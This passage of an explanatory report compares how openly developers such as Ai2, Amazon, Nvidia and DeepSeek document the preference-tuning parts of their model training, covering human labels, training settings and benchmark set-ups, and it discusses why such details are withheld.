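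The Handbook offered less help with data. Hugging Face released No Robots, 10,000 instructions with answers by skilled human writers, but these are examples for SFT, not preference comparisons. Zephyr's preference labels came from GPT-4. The team also promised a guide with lessons from gathering human preferences in practice. Much of what the public now knows about that work comes from a later textbook by Lambert, one of the Handbook's six authors.

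### How to train

Developers who want to learn the mechanics now have plenty of material. Ai2 has published the code and data for preference tuning in both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Chang and colleagues give the main settings for all eight of Rufus-Air's training stages in one table. In the RLHF stage, the learning rate was 0.000001, each batch had 768 prompts with five answers to each, and the policy was updated twice per batch. The stage ran on eight machines with eight Nvidia H200 processors each, plus one machine for the reward model. The team also gives the exact versions of its main software and lists the 17 public datasets it used for SFT, with their licences.

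Even this account is incomplete. The team describes a penalty for overlong answers but doesn't give its strength, so an outsider would have to find a suitable value by trial and error. Still, the account is much fuller than most. Chang and colleagues complain that accounts of post-training often "read more like a system card than like a reproducible recipe".

*DeepSeek-V4* describes its reinforcement learning settings only as "closely aligned" with DeepSeek's earlier work, so readers have to look up the older papers and guess what changed.

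The same document devotes far more space to engineering than to the human labels and grading criteria that determine what DeepSeek's model learns to prefer. In it, DeepSeek explains that its computers often interrupt a model partway through an answer to make room for more urgent work. Restarting the answer would leave too many short answers in the training data, because those are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write less. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the model produces it and resumes from the same point. Another team could lose weeks to this problem without knowing its cause.

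### What data to collect

Developers of open models have published AI preference labels in full along with their methods, but none has yet done the same for human labels. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models.

HelpSteer3-Preference gives a nearly complete account of how its data was collected. Besides the comparisons, Wang and colleagues published the labelling guidelines, the names of the vendors, and details of the labellers' countries and qualifications. Labellers had to justify each choice in one or two sentences. Those who judged code had to consider whether it had enough comments and followed established style, and those who worked in languages other than English had to penalise answers written in the wrong language. Another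 team could use this information to run a similar project.

Nvidia filtered the dataset to remove the pairs on which labellers disagreed most and any in which a labeller rejected both answers, so outsiders can't study the cases that people found hardest to judge. The answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, so they are off-policy for almost any model that a developer would train today.

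HelpSteer3 is also only part of the preference data for recent Nvidia models. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a reward model trained on HelpSteer3, on the parts of Arena's data that allow commercial use, and on "some more recently collected human preference data". Its account of RLHF doesn't give the size, vendor or annotator instructions for this last group. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also mentions newly collected preference data only in a single phrase. Nvidia has documented HelpSteer3 well and released several open-weight models, but outsiders can't reconstruct all the human preference data used to train them.

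In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), Nvidia calls the model family "open and transparent" and commits to releasing all the weights, the training recipes and more than 10 trillion tokens of data, but not all the data. Preference labels take up few tokens, so a developer could release nearly all its data, measured in tokens, and still withhold the most recent human judgements.

Labellers' pay is harder to find out than their qualifications. In the ethics statement for HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues say that Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the skills it needs and the local cost of living, and shows workers the rate on its platform, but they give no figure. Lambert asks how labellers' working conditions affect their judgements, and nobody can answer that from a dataset that lacks information about pay, time limits or workload.

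Published accounts also often omit the instructions given to labellers. The best-known public example is the set that OpenAI released for InstructGPT, a closed model from 2022 that is better documented in this respect than many current open-weight models.

### Which metrics to follow

Developers can now choose from dozens of public benchmarks, most of them with code. But a published score can be hard to interpret if the developer leaves out a setting. Tau2-Bench, for example, tests how well an assistant handles customer service, with another language model playing the customer. Nvidia and Amazon both tested Nemotron 3 Super on it:

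| Part of Tau2-Bench | Nvidia's score | Amazon's score |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 56.3 | 86.0 |
| Retail | 62.8 | 86.4 |
| Telecom | 64.4 | 72.4 |

Amazon's team used Claude Sonnet 5 to play the customer, while Nvidia doesn't name the model it used. Chang and colleagues found that changing only the model that plays the customer can move a score by up to 23.7 points. They had also rebuilt the test software, which may account for some of the remaining difference. Comparing Nvidia's published figures with Amazon's would therefore compare test set-ups as much as models.

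Chat scores have the same problem. Nvidia reports results on Arena-Hard v2 without naming the judge or the opponent, so Chang and colleagues warn that those results aren't on the same scale as their own. *Nemotron 3 Super* does link to the software packages and configuration files for most of its tests, which might contain some of the missing details. Amazon's team ran its non-agent tests through an internal tool, but that tool uses public code for scoring.

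It is even harder to learn which results developers act on. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes several rounds of RLHF. After each one, Nvidia tested the policy on internal chat benchmarks, looked for weaknesses, and prepared data to correct them. Another team could copy this loop but wouldn't know what the tests contained or which weaknesses Nvidia decided to fix. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, Nvidia explains that the reward model compared every answer with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4 31B. Nvidia again used an internal chat benchmark to test whether this worked. Ai2's vibe-test questions are also internal, and Marin's public evaluation policy remains unusual.

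### Five releases compared

The table covers only the parts of each recipe that concern preferences.

| Release | Preference pairs | Labellers and instructions | Reward model | Training settings | Failed preference experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Public | GPT-4o, with published criteria | Not needed for DPO | Public | Several |
| Olmo 3 | Public | GPT-4.1 or a rule based on model size | Not needed for DPO | Public | Several |
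| Rufus-Air | None; RLHF used public prompts | No new labelling | Public model from Skywork | Most, for every stage | Three |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Older sets public, newer labels only mentioned | Public for HelpSteer3 only | Released | Detailed for RLVR, not for RLHF | None in the account of RLHF |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Not released | A "minimal set" of human labels, with no size or instructions | The policy itself, with unpublished rubrics | Reference to earlier papers | None in the account of the reward model |

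The three most open recipes use no new human labels. An AI judge requires no vendor or paid annotators, and its instructions are a prompt that anyone can reuse, so Ai2 and Amazon had much less to withhold than Nvidia did. However, their disclosures don't help a developer who wants to collect preferences from people. If the judge is a closed model, its owner can also change or withdraw it, and others may then be unable to reproduce the labels.

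In its model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) says that the question-and-answer data for post-training came from its own research team, and that a small portion may be based on what users typed. It adds that people or programs may write or label these examples, but doesn't give the proportions. The weights and code have a permissive MIT licence, so a developer can use and modify the model freely while knowing very little about whose judgements shaped it.

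Reports of failed experiments save other teams from repeating them. Teams can learn from Amazon's three failures, for instance, that a public reward model can't reliably score requests with complex constraints. *Nemotron 3 Super* also records failures, but in stages other than RLHF. Training on one kind of task at a time severely lowered scores on other tests, and a single stage of SFT made the model worse at giving short answers to long inputs. The paper's two-paragraph account of RLHF mentions no failures.

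Two public indexes grade openness more broadly. The European Open Source AI Index marks individual models as open, partly open or closed on each item in a list, while the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators. Item-by-item grades are more useful for preference tuning. Nvidia, for example, documented HelpSteer3 thoroughly but has said almost nothing about its newer labels. A developer who needs human preference data has to know about each separately, and a total score would combine them.

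### Why developers hold things back

Contracts are the best-documented cause of these omissions. According to Lambert, they usually ban publishing the labels, but the ban can be in the fine print, and a team that signs without noticing it can't easily undo it later. Buyers can obtain the right to publish, however, as Nvidia did when it released the HelpSteer3 labels it had bought. Contracts also don't fully explain why labeling instructions stay private, since OpenAI and Nvidia have both released theirs.

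Competition probably explains more of what developers leave out than they admit, though the evidence is indirect. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data in 2025, despite having the strongest models, which suggests that good human labels remained valuable. Feuer reports that other new laboratories buy closed datasets from brokers and build private training software, sometimes releasing a weaker version of the software to the public. Nvidia names its older datasets but barely describes its newer labels, which fits the same explanation but could also be just a delay. Labelling for HelpSteer3 began around August 2024 and the data came out in March 2025, so Nvidia may yet publish the labels behind its 2026 models.

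Legal restrictions affect data more than methods. To release HelpSteer3 under a permissive licence, Nvidia replaced the ChatGPT replies in its source conversations with replies from other models. It also needed a contract with the French developer Mistral to publish answers from two of Mistral's models. One of the 17 datasets that Amazon used for SFT is for research only. Privacy is another obstacle if some examples come from users, a possibility DeepSeek's model card leaves open. These obstacles would not stop a company from publishing a learning rate or the number of people who labelled its data.

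Human labels are too expensive for most open groups to collect, which is a large part of why there are so few to publish. Writing up the work also takes time that people could spend training the next model. The foreword to Lambert's textbook, by a colleague from Hugging Face, describes a technique that becomes routine at a few companies and gets one paragraph in a paper. A year later, another team spends four months rediscovering what its inventors could have explained in an afternoon. Nobody had written it down because it "wasn't anyone's job".

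Some knowledge is hard to write down even for people who want to share it. Lambert calls the design of a labelling interface more an art than a science. He notes that people may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too quickly, so a label can reflect an answer's speed as well as its content. A team might never notice this effect, and so be unable to report it. Chang and colleagues sensibly mark which of their conclusions come from experience and which from controlled experiments.

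Each of these causes explains some omissions better than others. Contracts and competition are the most plausible reasons for withholding human labels. Training settings are easy to report, since Amazon fitted most of those for eight stages into a single table. A company that leaves them out of a long technical report has either chosen to keep them private or seen no benefit in publishing them. Tacit knowledge better explains why accounts omit the reasons for a choice, such as why a team stopped training when it did or trusted one model over another with similar scores.

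### How much of the gap has closed

Supporters of fully open development can reply that the most useful parts are already public. In 2023 a newcomer had Zephyr's recipe and a few small datasets, but a newcomer in 2026 can download hundreds of thousands of preference pairs, repeat Ai2's training, and change one part at a time. Outsiders can also find problems that the developers missed, as Goodfire did when it traced Olmo 3's unwanted habits back to the model's training pairs.

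Marin goes further by publishing its work as it happens. Feuer describes a public map of more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball, each with its data, code, experiments and the decisions behind it. The map includes unsuccessful versions that most projects would have discarded. It is the closest thing to a published record of tacit judgement, although a newcomer may struggle to find the important decisions in it. Researchers from outside the project's two main institutions also contributed substantially for the first time. One taught Snowball to correct its mistakes, and another worked on its reinforcement learning software.

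Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. That is close enough for many research questions, but fully open projects will be late to encounter problems that appear only in the newest models. Feuer also acknowledges that very little high-quality public data exists for reinforcement learning.

Lambert is less satisfied with the state of the literature. In a talk at Cornell University in November 2026, he argued that open research on post-training still has "a lot of empty space" around ideas that will matter in five or more years. He regards this as an opportunity for researchers as well as a problem. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), Lambert lists six neglected subjects:

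- the design of the software that manages a model's context and tools
- character training, including its effects on safety and trust
- open environments for reinforcement learning
- control over how much a model reasons before it answers
- laws that predict the results of larger reinforcement learning runs
- similar laws for groups of models that work together

Only character training is mainly about preferences. The Handbook dealt with how to do something that companies had already done, whereas most of Lambert's questions concern a kind of training that barely existed in 2023. Open researchers have largely caught up on the basic methods of preference tuning, but the wider subject has grown faster than they can document it.

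Lambert is also concerned about money, because he expects complete post-training at the leading level to become unaffordable for most groups, as pretraining did at the start of 2023. He cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis on how Anthropic and OpenAI together divide their computing power. The share for post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. The later figures are estimates. Lambert runs Trillium Labs, a new non-profit that works on post-training, so he has an interest in persuading funders that the problem is urgent but solvable.

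Amazon's costs mostly support Lambert, but less so for preference tuning. Chang and colleagues used 64 machines for about 13 days, or 832 machine-days, on SFT alone. The RLHF stage used nine machines, and Ai2 needed only one for DPO on a much smaller Tülu 3 model. Chang and colleagues' agents also needed a service for running code safely, which cost about $10,000 a month to maintain. Agent tasks are expensive partly because they are slow. In a production run at Microsoft AI that Lambert cites, the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes, compared with two minutes for instruction-following.

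A university group can therefore still afford to experiment with preference tuning on a finished open model, but not to retrain the stages around it. As a result, it will struggle to find out whether a different SFT stage or longer agent training would have changed the result.
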